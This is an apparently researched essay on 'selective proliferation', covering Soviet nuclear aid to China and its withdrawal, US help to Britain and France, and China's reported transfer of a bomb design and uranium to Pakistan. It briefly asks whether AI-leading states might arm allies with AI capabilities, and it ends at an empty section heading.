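# Selective proliferation: how great powers arm allies and client states, from nuclear weapons to AI

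## What is selective proliferation?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Nuclear-armed states have spent decades trying to prevent it with treaties, sanctions, export controls and pressure on their own allies. Several of them have also helped a chosen partner build or improve a bomb. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for plants that make bomb material, and signed a treaty against such help eight years after the supplies stopped. The United States signed the same treaty and then secretly advised France on its weapons in the 1970s. China gave Pakistan a bomb design.

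In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig counted nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received help that bore directly on making a bomb, which is a large share given that the leading nuclear powers say they oppose such help. *Exporting the Bomb*, a Belfer Center notice for a Harvard seminar, says that nearly every nuclear-armed state had substantial help from a more advanced one, but that is true only if help is defined broadly.

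Selective proliferation is a state's deliberate transfer of a dangerous capability to chosen partners while it opposes the spread of that capability to others. The state that provides the capability is the supplier, and the state or group that receives it is the recipient. The transfer need not include a finished weapon, and helping an ally improve an existing arsenal also counts. Among the historical suppliers, China fits this definition least well. The United States and the Soviet Union were campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons by the 1960s, but China denounced their campaign for years as a way to protect a monopoly and only slowly came to support it.

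American commentators now use the phrase more loosely. Foreign Policy In Focus' *More Nuclear States Is Not a Recipe for Greater Security* criticizes pundits who advocate "selective proliferation", by which they mean that more US allies should go nuclear. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) attacks one such proposal, a November 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond argued that Germany, Japan and Canada should have nuclear weapons. In the preface to Hoell's *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (2026), Brad Roberts raises the possibility of "very select proliferation" to one or a few allies in special circumstances, but adds that it would probably do far-reaching damage to the wider effort against proliferation.

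"Friendly proliferation" is the more common term, but its users disagree about what it covers. For *Friendly Proliferation*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed 42 American experts, 32 of whom had in mind an ally that builds its own arsenal from scratch. CSIS also distinguishes an active American posture, in which Washington aids or speeds up the ally's programme, from a passive one of "silent acquiescence". Only the active posture involves a transfer. In the 1980s, Pakistan received both kinds of treatment at once, as China supplied it and the United States acquiesced. According to Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

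In 1965 William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that colleagues who wanted to make exceptions for friendly countries were assuming "that proliferation could be controlled as selectively as we might like" (quoted by Dalton). His objection is fair, so "selective" can only describe what the supplier intends. Whether the capability then stays with the chosen partner has to be established case by case.

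### Practices that resemble it

Stationing is the practice most easily mistaken for selective proliferation. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in some NATO countries, and some of those allies train to deliver them in war. Washington retains sole custody of the warheads, so the host country gets protection and a part in the planning but does not get a bomb. Lawyers still dispute whether the arrangement is compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) treats the problem as intractable. The definition of selective proliferation depends on custody. Four of the experts in the CSIS interviews used "friendly proliferation" for a scheme that would give allies more operational control over American warheads, or the warheads themselves, and a handover of that kind would be selective proliferation.

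Civilian nuclear trade covers goods and services such as reactors, fuel and training, for electricity and research. The United States conducts the most significant part of its trade under "123 agreements", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act. NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation* lists agreements with 22 countries, as well as Taiwan and two international bodies, and notes that an agreement alone does not authorise any particular shipment. Enrichment, which raises the share of the useful isotope in uranium, blurs the boundary between civilian trade and weapons assistance because it can make both the fuel that most power reactors burn and material for a bomb. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* therefore ranks enrichment and the chemical separation of plutonium as the most sensitive nuclear technologies. Ordinary reactors seem to be less of a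 concern. Kroenig found that countries that had foreign help in building one were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb, although the result was statistically significant in only some of his models.

Theft and espionage involve no willing supplier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed design secrets from the wartime American bomb project to Moscow. The Soviet Union gained a great deal, but the United States had not chosen to share them.

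Private smugglers sell willingly, but their sales are not selective proliferation because no government backs them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared a black market in bomb material from poorly guarded Russian stores, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* judged that little weapons-usable material had leaked out. The case of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002, is harder to classify. Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted without its authority. Kroenig calls the transfers state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term" because, he argues, heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. He cites two books by journalists and an article by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which are respectable sources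 but not Pakistani government documents. If Kroenig is right, Pakistan was a supplier state and Khan was its agent.

### What a bomb programme needs

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a working design, an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon, and people who can make these work together. Outsiders have helped states with each of these, but some are harder to get than others.

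Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Natural uranium is unsuitable because it contains too little uranium-235, the fissile isotope. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* puts the share at about 0.7 percent, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually to under 5 percent for power reactors, 20 percent for some research reactors and about 90 percent for weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Uranium at the upper end of this range is called highly enriched uranium, or HEU. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as it runs, and engineers must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

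For most countries, a bomb programme succeeds or fails on getting fissile material. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, calls this difficulty the "greatest single obstacle". The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* reaches the same conclusion. The plants that make the material are expensive, require an industrial base and are hard to hide. Rivals that learn of them may act, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Iraq then spent ten years and many billions of dollars trying a series of enrichment methods, but never got a bomb. A supplier that provides a plant or the material itself spares the recipient most of this difficulty.

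Getting a weapon design is a lesser obstacle, though not a small one. The basic principles have been public for decades, but the details remain secret. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a determined state could reconstruct much of the detail given enough time and money, and a proven design saves both. Kroenig reports the belief that Pakistan would have had great difficulty developing its type of weapon without the Chinese design.

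Skilled people are an important part of nuclear assistance. Engineers learn much of what they know about running an enrichment plant by breaking things, and they cannot fully write it down. When China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a few experienced people could speed up a weapon design programme, mainly by steering it away from ideas that would not work. Advice alone can therefore help a great deal, even if the supplier provides no drawings. Kroenig cites a more sceptical view from Alexander Montgomery, who argued in 2005 that recipients without long experience of their own will struggle even after they have the equipment.

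Delivery usually ranks last in difficulty. A nuclear weapon is so destructive that it need not land very accurately, though building a warhead that will survive a missile flight or years in storage takes much more work. A country that has already tested a bomb has the material and a working design, so its harder problems are making lighter warheads, better missiles, or submarines that an enemy cannot find. American help to Britain has mostly been of this kind, and Dalton describes it as integral to sustaining the British nuclear submarine force.

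### Sensitive nuclear assistance

Kroenig created the best-known measure of nuclear help, which focuses on the hardest steps in making a weapon. He defines sensitive nuclear assistance as the state-sponsored transfer of the key materials and technologies for making nuclear weapons to a state that doesn't have them. He counts three kinds: help with designing and building the weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it. His list has twelve recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997.

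Kroenig leaves out research and power reactors, uranium mining, fuel services, scientific exchanges, bombers and missiles. He admits that the line is "often fuzzy in practice" and defends it as the one that most scientists already draw. His definition includes some transfers that hardly resemble arming a friend, such as French reprocessing technology for Japan and German enrichment technology for Brazil, since neither Japan nor Brazil has built a bomb.

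Sensitive nuclear assistance excludes, by definition, help to states that already have nuclear weapons. This is the most important omission, and it appears in a footnote. Kroenig's list therefore leaves out Britain, which tested a bomb in 1952, six years before the United States agreed to share weapon information with it, and France, which tested one in 1960. This is reasonable for his purpose, since he wanted to know whether foreign help makes a state more likely to acquire its first bomb, but it removes the two clearest examples of a superpower helping its friends. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) uses the same narrower set of cases to develop its theory that suppliers help when the recipient's bomb would constrain an enemy more than themselves. Selective proliferation is wider in this respect, because it includes help to Britain and France.

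### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the four main cases

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

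In Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The ban on transfers therefore applies to all recipients, including close allies and armed groups, while the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. In return, Article IV confirms the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy.

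None of the four main cases is a clear breach of these articles. Soviet help to China ended eight years before the treaty existed. American help to Britain began a decade before the treaty and has continued since, but the ban on assistance does not apply because Britain counts as a nuclear-weapon state. China supplied Pakistan well after the treaty came into force, but before joining it in 1992, and Pakistan has never joined. American help to France is the least clear-cut case, because the United States had joined the treaty by then, while France did not join until 1992. Yet France had exploded a bomb before the 1967 cut-off, so under the wording of Articles I and IX the United States could advise it on weapons, provided it did not hand over a weapon or control of one.

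| Supplier | Recipient | Dates | What the supplier gave | Had the recipient already tested a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China | 1958–1960 | Key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants; training for technicians | No (first test 1964) |
| China | Pakistan | 1981–1986 | Highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology, a weapon design | No (first test 1998) |
| United States | Britain | From 1958 | Weapon design information; later, missiles for submarines | Yes (1952) |
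| United States | France | 1970s, in secret | Technical advice on warheads and missiles | Yes (1960) |

Governments may face the same choice with advanced AI. The most capable AI models can already help with cyberattacks, and governments worry that they could also help design weapons. The states that lead in AI have allies, as well as client states that depend on them for security, arms or money, and proxies that fight for their ends. Would rival AI powers give these partners dangerous AI capabilities while condemning any terrorist who acquired them?

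## Why did the Soviet Union help China build a bomb, and why did it stop?

In October 1954 Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, visited Beijing, and the Chinese leader Mao Zedong asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was surprised. He told Mao that Soviet weapons already protected China, so it should spend its scarce capital on economic growth, and he offered a small research reactor instead. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) bases this account on Chinese Foreign Ministry files, Russian documents and interviews with participants. Three years later Khrushchev promised Mao a sample atomic bomb, but in June 1959 he went back on the promise.

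### From a research reactor to a promised bomb

Mao did not want to rely on Soviet protection. The United States had threatened China with nuclear attack during a crisis over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955, and in April 1956 Mao told the party's leaders that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing". The leadership had already approved a weapons programme in secret on 15 January 1955, two days before the Soviet government publicly offered China and several Eastern European countries help with the peaceful use of atomic energy.

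Under an agreement of 20 January 1955, Soviet geologists helped China look for uranium. China would keep what it needed and sell the surplus to the Soviet Union. In a second agreement, of 27 April, the Soviet Union promised to design and help build a research reactor and a cyclotron, a particle accelerator for physics experiments. It also promised to supply fuel for the reactor and train Chinese physicists. From 1956, some of China's best physicists worked at a joint institute of the socialist countries in Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half of the institute's costs and China paid a fifth.

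Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled that the Chinese repeatedly said their main purpose was to learn how to extract material for a bomb, and that Moscow declined to respond. Moscow also offered little at first when the Chinese requested missiles. In September 1956 it offered some teaching materials and university places for 50 students. In March 1957 it added two R-1 missiles, a design derived from the German V-2 of the Second World War.

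On 22 July 1957 Arkhipov told Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, that the Soviet government was now willing to help with advanced weapons. Nie took a delegation of more than 40 people to Moscow, and on 15 October the two governments signed the New Defense Technical Accord. The Soviet Union promised a sample atomic bomb with blueprints, uranium enrichment equipment, the uranium gas needed to start the enrichment plant, and missiles and help making them. The chief Soviet negotiator told Nie that his government had never offered such an agreement before.

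Some of the help came quickly. In December 1957 two trains brought R-2 missiles and their equipment to the Chinese border, and 103 Soviet specialists went to teach Chinese soldiers how to use them. The R-2 was an improved V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. In 1958 the main Soviet nuclear agency sent 111 experts and 43 geologists, and the research reactor outside Beijing started up that June.

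In the same month a group of weapons scientists arrived from Arzamas-16, the laboratory that designed Soviet warheads. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) reports that they stayed until 2 August and taught Chinese specialists how a bomb detonates and how to assemble one. An official at the Soviet atomic ministry had told the specialists bound for China that the Chinese wanted to make a bomb and "we should tell them how to do it". But their orders allowed each to lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced design. Shen and Xia therefore reject Khrushchev's later boast that he had kept no secrets from the Chinese. Nie thought the Soviets wanted China to copy their third-rate or outdated equipment so that the Soviet Union would stay well ahead.

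### Why Khrushchev agreed

The traditional explanation is socialist solidarity. In a 1999 article that Shen and Xia set out to correct, the historian Victor Gobarev described Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world revolution, who armed China because he thought it his most important ally. Khrushchev gave a similar account in his memoirs, calling the help a "no-brainer" because the two countries needed a common defence (quoted in Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024, *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*).

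Soviet scientists made a more practical case for helping allies. In April 1954, six months before Khrushchev went to Beijing, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb project, and the minister in charge of it wrote to the Soviet premier. They proposed giving China a reactor, a cyclotron and another particle accelerator. They argued that the United States was supporting nuclear research in Western Europe to exploit the results, and that the socialist countries should respond by pooling their own scientists. A later letter extended the proposal to Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ichikawa, who found both letters in Kurchatov's collected works, concludes that the scientists' aims were never purely peaceful.

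The letters largely explain the 1955 offer, which went to several allies and closely resembled what Kurchatov had proposed. They explain the 1957 accord less well, because supplying a sample bomb goes far beyond supplying a research reactor. Solidarity doesn't explain the accord well either, because China was already a socialist ally in 1954, when Khrushchev refused.

A second explanation is that Moscow wanted Chinese uranium. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai argued that the Soviet programme could not advance without it, and that Moscow unofficially promised full-scale help in the winter of 1955–56 to get it. There was some trade of this kind. The Nuclear Museum describes China's sale of surplus uranium as its side of the 1955 bargain, and Kurchatov's second letter cites the uranium in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia as a reason to bring those countries in.

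Historians disagree about what happened to the uranium agreement in 1956, even though they cite the same file in the Chinese Foreign Ministry archive. Shen and Xia found that Moscow itself asked that July to revise the agreement so that it could withdraw its investment and leave the mines to China, while its experts stayed on. They take this as proof that Lewis and Xue were wrong, since a government desperate for ore would hardly give up its stake in the mines. In the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, Austin Jersild describes the same revision as a Chinese favour, after which China began to export uranium to the Soviet Union. Both accounts could be true. If Jersild is right, though, China agreed to export its uranium more than a year before Moscow promised it a bomb, so Moscow is unlikely to have made that promise in exchange for the ore.

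Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev helped China to win Mao's political support. In 1954 he was competing with other Soviet leaders to succeed Stalin, and good relations with Mao would strengthen him. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues, the so-called Anti-Party Group, to remove him. He then sent Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the party's ruling Presidium, to Beijing to ask for Mao's views. Mao met Mikoyan on 5 July and backed Khrushchev. Arkhipov brought the good news about weapons 17 days later. Moscow had taken more than six months to answer an earlier set of Chinese requests.

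The sequence of events suggests that Khrushchev was repaying Mao, but it is the main evidence for that view. Shen and Xia write that they "strongly believe" this was his motive, but they cite no document in which he says so. Other historians date the decision earlier. Pantsov and Pivovarov place it in the spring of 1957, before the June crisis, based on an account co-written by Evgeny Negin, one of the weapons scientists who went to China. Ichikawa mentions a secret agreement of 15 May 1957 to provide a model bomb, citing a Russian work. That agreement is not among the six nuclear accords that Shen and Xia list, and the date may be a mistake for 15 October.

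Even if the earlier dates are right, Khrushchev may have been trading weapons for support. By the spring of 1957 he already owed Mao for China's help in managing the upheavals in Poland and Hungary the previous autumn, and Nie's memoirs link the improved Soviet attitude to that help. In December 1957, two months after the accord, Beijing also publicly endorsed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* treats that endorsement as part of an exchange of Chinese support on disarmament for Soviet technology.

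A trade would also explain why Moscow gave the help so grudgingly. Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, found that Soviet leaders had turned down earlier requests because they thought China's economy and technology were too weak and that Soviet weapons could protect it. They still held that view after they widened the help in 1957. Khrushchev apparently gave Mao something he thought China did not need, which is easier to understand as part of a political trade than as an act of faith in an ally. He was probably returning more than one favour, and the June crisis may only have led him to do it sooner.

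### How the help ended

As late as 24 April 1958, Khrushchev assured the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the sample bomb would come soon. Six days earlier his defence minister had proposed that the two countries jointly build a long-wave radio station in China to communicate with submarines in the Pacific, with the Soviet Union paying 70 percent of the cost. Mao wanted the station but insisted that China pay for it and own it. In July the Soviet ambassador made things much worse. China had asked for help with submarines, and he proposed a joint fleet based in ports along China's coast. Mao told him that he was no different from Stalin and that the Russians wanted to control China.

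Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July to repair the damage. He denied ever wanting a joint fleet and gave way on the radio station. Mao shouted at him, blew smoke in his face and held one of their meetings beside a swimming pool. After Khrushchev left, staff at the Soviet embassy told their colleagues on the weapons programme that they could start packing, according to Pantsov and Pivovarov.

On 23 August, less than three weeks after the visit, China began shelling Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the rival government in Taiwan. It had not consulted Moscow. During the fighting, the Chinese recovered an unexploded Sidewinder, a new American air-to-air missile that Taiwan's air force had fired. Moscow asked for it, but the Chinese ignored the request, then said they were still studying the missile. That reply infuriated Khrushchev, who withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, a newer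 Soviet missile with a longer range. When the Chinese finally handed over the Sidewinder months later, its heat-seeking sensor was missing.

Meanwhile, Soviet officials kept finding reasons to delay sending the sample bomb. They first asked the Chinese to build a storeroom for it, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. The Chinese improved it and Soviet inspectors approved it, but the bomb still did not come. According to a Russian oral history, the bomb and its documents sat in sealed railway cars, guarded day and night, for about half a year while officials waited for an order. Eventually a deputy minister telephoned the Central Committee to ask what to do.

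The Soviet Central Committee gave its reason for stopping in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which a diplomat handed to Zhou six days later. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has an English translation, *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). The Committee cited the talks in Geneva, where the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. It warned that if Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China a sample bomb, "they may seriously wreck all the efforts undertaken by the socialist countries" for peace. It added that if the three powers did sign a ban, a Chinese test could give the West grounds to abandon it and blame the Soviet Union.

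The letter withheld the bomb's design but offered to keep helping China build a nuclear industry, which it described as the basis for producing nuclear weapons. The Central Committee was thus still willing to help with fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb programme. Soviet experts thought that China would need at least two more years to produce this material and would have no use for the full design data before then. Moscow proposed to decide at that point what to do, and promised in the meantime to defend the whole socialist camp with its own weapons.

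Even that help dwindled after Khrushchev and the Chinese leaders quarrelled again in October 1959. Soviet officials slowed deliveries and stopped specialists from giving out important data. The commander of the Soviet missile forces told a general posted to China not to answer any Chinese questions. In June 1960 Moscow recalled its experts from the Institute of Atomic Energy. On 8 July five men installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou left China. By 23 August every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had gone. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

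The two governments had agreed on 30 nuclear industrial projects. Shen and Xia report that by September 1960 nine were complete and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The table shows what happened to the main items.

| What Moscow had agreed to help with | Position in August 1960 |
|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | In place since 1958 |
| Training in nuclear engineering and design | About 260 Chinese trained by the end of 1959 |
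| R-2 missiles | Delivered from December 1957 |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Main plant basically complete |
| Reactor to make plutonium | Foundations only |
| Reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium | Still awaiting a decision |
| Sample bomb and technical data | Never delivered |

The table rows on the plants come from the official Chinese history that Ichikawa quotes. The uranium project had fared much better than the plutonium project, and Ichikawa thinks this partly explains why China gave priority to a uranium bomb. The Chinese still had difficult work to do at Lanzhou. The plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through porous barriers, and the Soviet Union had not shared its advanced barrier technology.

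### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

The test-ban talks were a real concern. The Soviet Union had stopped its own tests in March 1958 to put pressure on Washington and London, and by June 1959 the negotiators in Geneva had agreed on most of a treaty. But Moscow had already been campaigning against nuclear tests when it promised China the bomb in 1957, so its wish for a ban alone cannot explain the change. By 1959 Moscow had more to lose, because a treaty was closer. China had also become less cooperative. Arkhipov recalled that when Moscow asked Beijing in 1958 to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons, Beijing did not reply. When Moscow asked about nuclear proliferation the following year, Beijing curtly told it to deliver the promised equipment.

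Shen and Xia put more weight on the Taiwan Strait crisis, which they think convinced Khrushchev that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote that his father consulted the atomic minister after the crisis and decided to reconsider providing the sample bomb. By his account, if relations did not improve, the later China mastered atomic technology, the better. Roland Timerbaev, who wrote a Russian history of the aid, also thought Khrushchev feared China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the West.

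Khrushchev's conduct during the crisis complicates this view. On 16 September 1958 he urged the Chinese ambassador to intensify the shelling, "giving them hell with the artillery", and offered bombers armed with missiles, which would remain Soviet property and have Soviet crews but fly under Chinese command. Thirteen days later the two governments signed a further agreement on China's nuclear industry. Khrushchev does not seem to have objected to pressure on Taiwan as such. Judging by his complaints to Mao, he was angry that China acted without telling him while the rest of the world held the Soviet Union partly responsible.

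Mao's talk about nuclear war also alarmed Khrushchev. In November 1957 Mao told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive in a socialist world. After the specialists left in 1960, the Soviet Foreign Ministry compiled a list of such remarks by Chinese leaders. But Moscow had heard similar things for years. Early in 1955, according to Jersild's Wilson Center essay, the Chinese ambassador told a Soviet diplomat that Mao believed China could lose 100 million people or more in an American nuclear attack and keep fighting. Khrushchev promised the bomb after that conversation, and the help continued for more than a year after Mao's speech. The shelling of Jinmen may have made him take the talk more seriously. Gobarev thought Khrushchev also feared that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union, and the two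 countries did come close to war in 1969.

Khrushchev later gave a blunter reason than the one in the letter. He asked why the Soviet leaders should supply a bomb "like obedient slaves" while the Chinese were denouncing them. This is doubtful as an account of June 1959, because the two parties did not begin to attack each other openly in the press until 1960. But they had certainly begun to quarrel in private. Chinese leaders distrusted Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence with the West, and he scoffed at the people's communes Mao was setting up in the countryside.

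Khrushchev also needed Mao less than before. He had added the premiership to his party post in March 1958, and no rival could threaten him. He could now safely offend Mao, and the quarrels over the fleet, Jinmen and the Sidewinder gave him a reason to. The Geneva talks then gave him an explanation he could put in a letter to an ally, and it was at least partly true. Shen and Xia believe that he meant the letter as a warning, since other military help continued. In September 1959, three months after the letter, he approved sending six more defence specialists to China.

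By the summer of 1960, Khrushchev had given up on warnings. He recalled Soviet experts from every branch of the Chinese economy, including the bomb programme.

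## Why did China give Pakistan a bomb design and uranium?

China never received the sample bomb that Khrushchev had promised, but some twenty years later it gave Pakistan a bomb design and uranium. Smith and Warrick, in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, reported that a Pakistani military plane left Ürümqi, in western China, in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, and that China also supplied the drawings of a bomb it had already tested. Their main source was A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. In their full Washington Post article, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009), Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said he knew of no other case of a nuclear-armed state giving a non-nuclear one highly enriched uranium for military use.

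### What each side gave

Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, and in May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. That September Khan, then a metallurgist at a Dutch firm that worked for the European enrichment company Urenco, wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to offer his services. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with contacts at nearly 100 suppliers and copies of blueprints for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium gas.

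The blueprints gave Pakistan something to trade. By Khan's account, Bhutto and the dying Mao Zedong set the terms of a nuclear exchange in mid-1976. That August, Bhutto told US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger about his talk with Mao but avoided sensitive subjects, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*. In September, Khan went to Beijing for Mao's funeral and spent several days briefing three senior Chinese weapons officials on the European centrifuges. China was still enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, the method Soviet engineers had brought to Lanzhou, which uses far more electricity than centrifuges do.

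Khan wrote in *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife* that Pakistani engineers then put up a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong, in central China, and sent 135 planeloads of machines and instruments. He said China gave Pakistan 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, which his colleagues were struggling to make themselves. Five of those tons were already enriched to 3 percent. He added that China had helped his rivals at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission with a plant to make the gas, a reactor to produce plutonium and a reprocessing plant.

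After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, feared that Israel or India would do the same to Pakistan. He sent Khan and a general to Beijing to borrow enough weapons-grade uranium for a few bombs, and Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, approved. Khan recalled that Chinese soldiers packed the uranium in Ürümqi. Pakistan kept it in storage until 1985, when Khan asked whether China wanted it back. The Chinese replied that it was now a gift "in gratitude" for Pakistani help, and Khan's laboratory made it into parts for two weapons.

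The soldiers had packed 50 kilograms of uranium in five boxes, each holding ten one-kilogram ingots. Khan called this "enough for two weapons", or 25 kilograms apiece. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, similarly estimates that a state might make one bomb from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, allowing for waste. At 90 percent enrichment, 50 kilograms of uranium would contain 45 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly less than the agency's figure for two bombs.

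### How far to trust Khan

Khan wrote these accounts when he had good reason to blame others. In the letter to his wife, dated 10 December 2003, he said the government wanted to make him a scapegoat and told her to contact the journalist Simon Henderson if it moved against him. He wrote a longer narrative for Pakistani intelligence officers after they detained him in January 2004. In both, he maintained that generals and politicians had approved his foreign dealings. He also gave different accounts of how Pakistan got the uranium. In the longer narrative, a Chinese minister "gifted" it at Khan's personal request, but elsewhere Khan said Zia had wanted a loan, which China turned into a gift three years later. The Post's reporters established that the papers were genuine and corroborated much of the content through interviews, but a specialist writing for Arms Control Wonk (2011) cautioned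 that the papers "may not be reliable".

American intelligence files written two decades before Khan fell from favour support part of the story. In September 1979 an American arms control official told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. By June 1982 new evidence pointed to a "significant" Chinese role in designing the weapon, according to the CIA's *State/INR Request for Update of Pak SNIE* (1982). *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) includes a secret estimate from January 1983 in which analysts thought China might have handed over "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information". By June 1983 State Department officials had concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce fissile material and possibly design a bomb,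 according to a paper in a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute in Washington. Investigators later found Chinese-language design papers in Libya, which had got them from Khan's network.

The January 1983 estimate also differs from Khan's account of how the deal began. American analysts believed that in 1974, two years before Mao and Bhutto met, China gave "verbal consent" to help with a "nuclear blast". They described the 1976 commitment as "hedged and conditional", so Mao may have promised less at the meeting than Khan later believed.

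There is less evidence for the uranium than for the design. The declassified passages describe Chinese help with making fissile material but not a delivery of it, though censors removed much of the text. Fred McGoldrick, a senior State Department official under Reagan and Clinton, recalled that Washington learned of the uranium transfer in the 1980s and confronted China, which denied it. Other officials told the Post that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan had the characteristic signatures of China's bomb programme. The particles are good evidence that Chinese material reached Pakistan, but not of how much. China almost certainly gave Pakistan a weapon design and probably gave it weapons-grade uranium, but the figure of 50 kilograms comes from Khan.

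The dates conflict as well. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (Milan, 2017) quotes a history by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, who dates the transfer to 1981 rather than 1982. His account is not fully independent, since it relies partly on A. Q. Khan's letter. A. Q. Khan's dates for his own laboratory's progress are more doubtful. He said in a 2009 television interview, summarised in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009), that he had told Zia in December 1984 that a bomb was ready to test at a week's notice. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Pakistan-China* (1985) relays reports that Pakistan acquired a weapon in October 1985, and Burr thinks it barely had one in 1987. A. Q. Khan also claimed that Pakistan had made a few bombs of its own before it used the Chinese uranium. If Burr is right, he exaggerated, and Pakistan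 needed the loan more than he admitted.

China has consistently denied helping any country get the bomb. In 2009 its Foreign Ministry declined to discuss Khan's specific assertions and said China strictly observed its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined ten years after the reported flight. The Hindu reported that Pakistan called the Post's story "baseless". But within days, Pakistani prosecutors accused Khan of leaking national secrets and asked judges to stop him talking to foreign journalists, according to Gulf News' *Khan affirms story on nuclear dealings*.

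Some sources claim that China also tested a bomb for Pakistan, but this is unproven. The Nuclear Museum states as fact that the test took place on 26 May 1990 at Lop Nur, China's test site. The claim is chiefly associated with Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, and Danny Stillman, an American intelligence officer who toured China's nuclear weapons establishments. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) draws on Stillman's visits. Neither Khan's letter, which lists what China gave, nor the National Security Archive's summary of American files from 1989 to 1992 mentions a test. The letter's omission is weak evidence against one, because Khan's rivals at the Atomic Energy Commission developed Pakistan's first weapons and might have arranged a test without him.

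### Why China agreed

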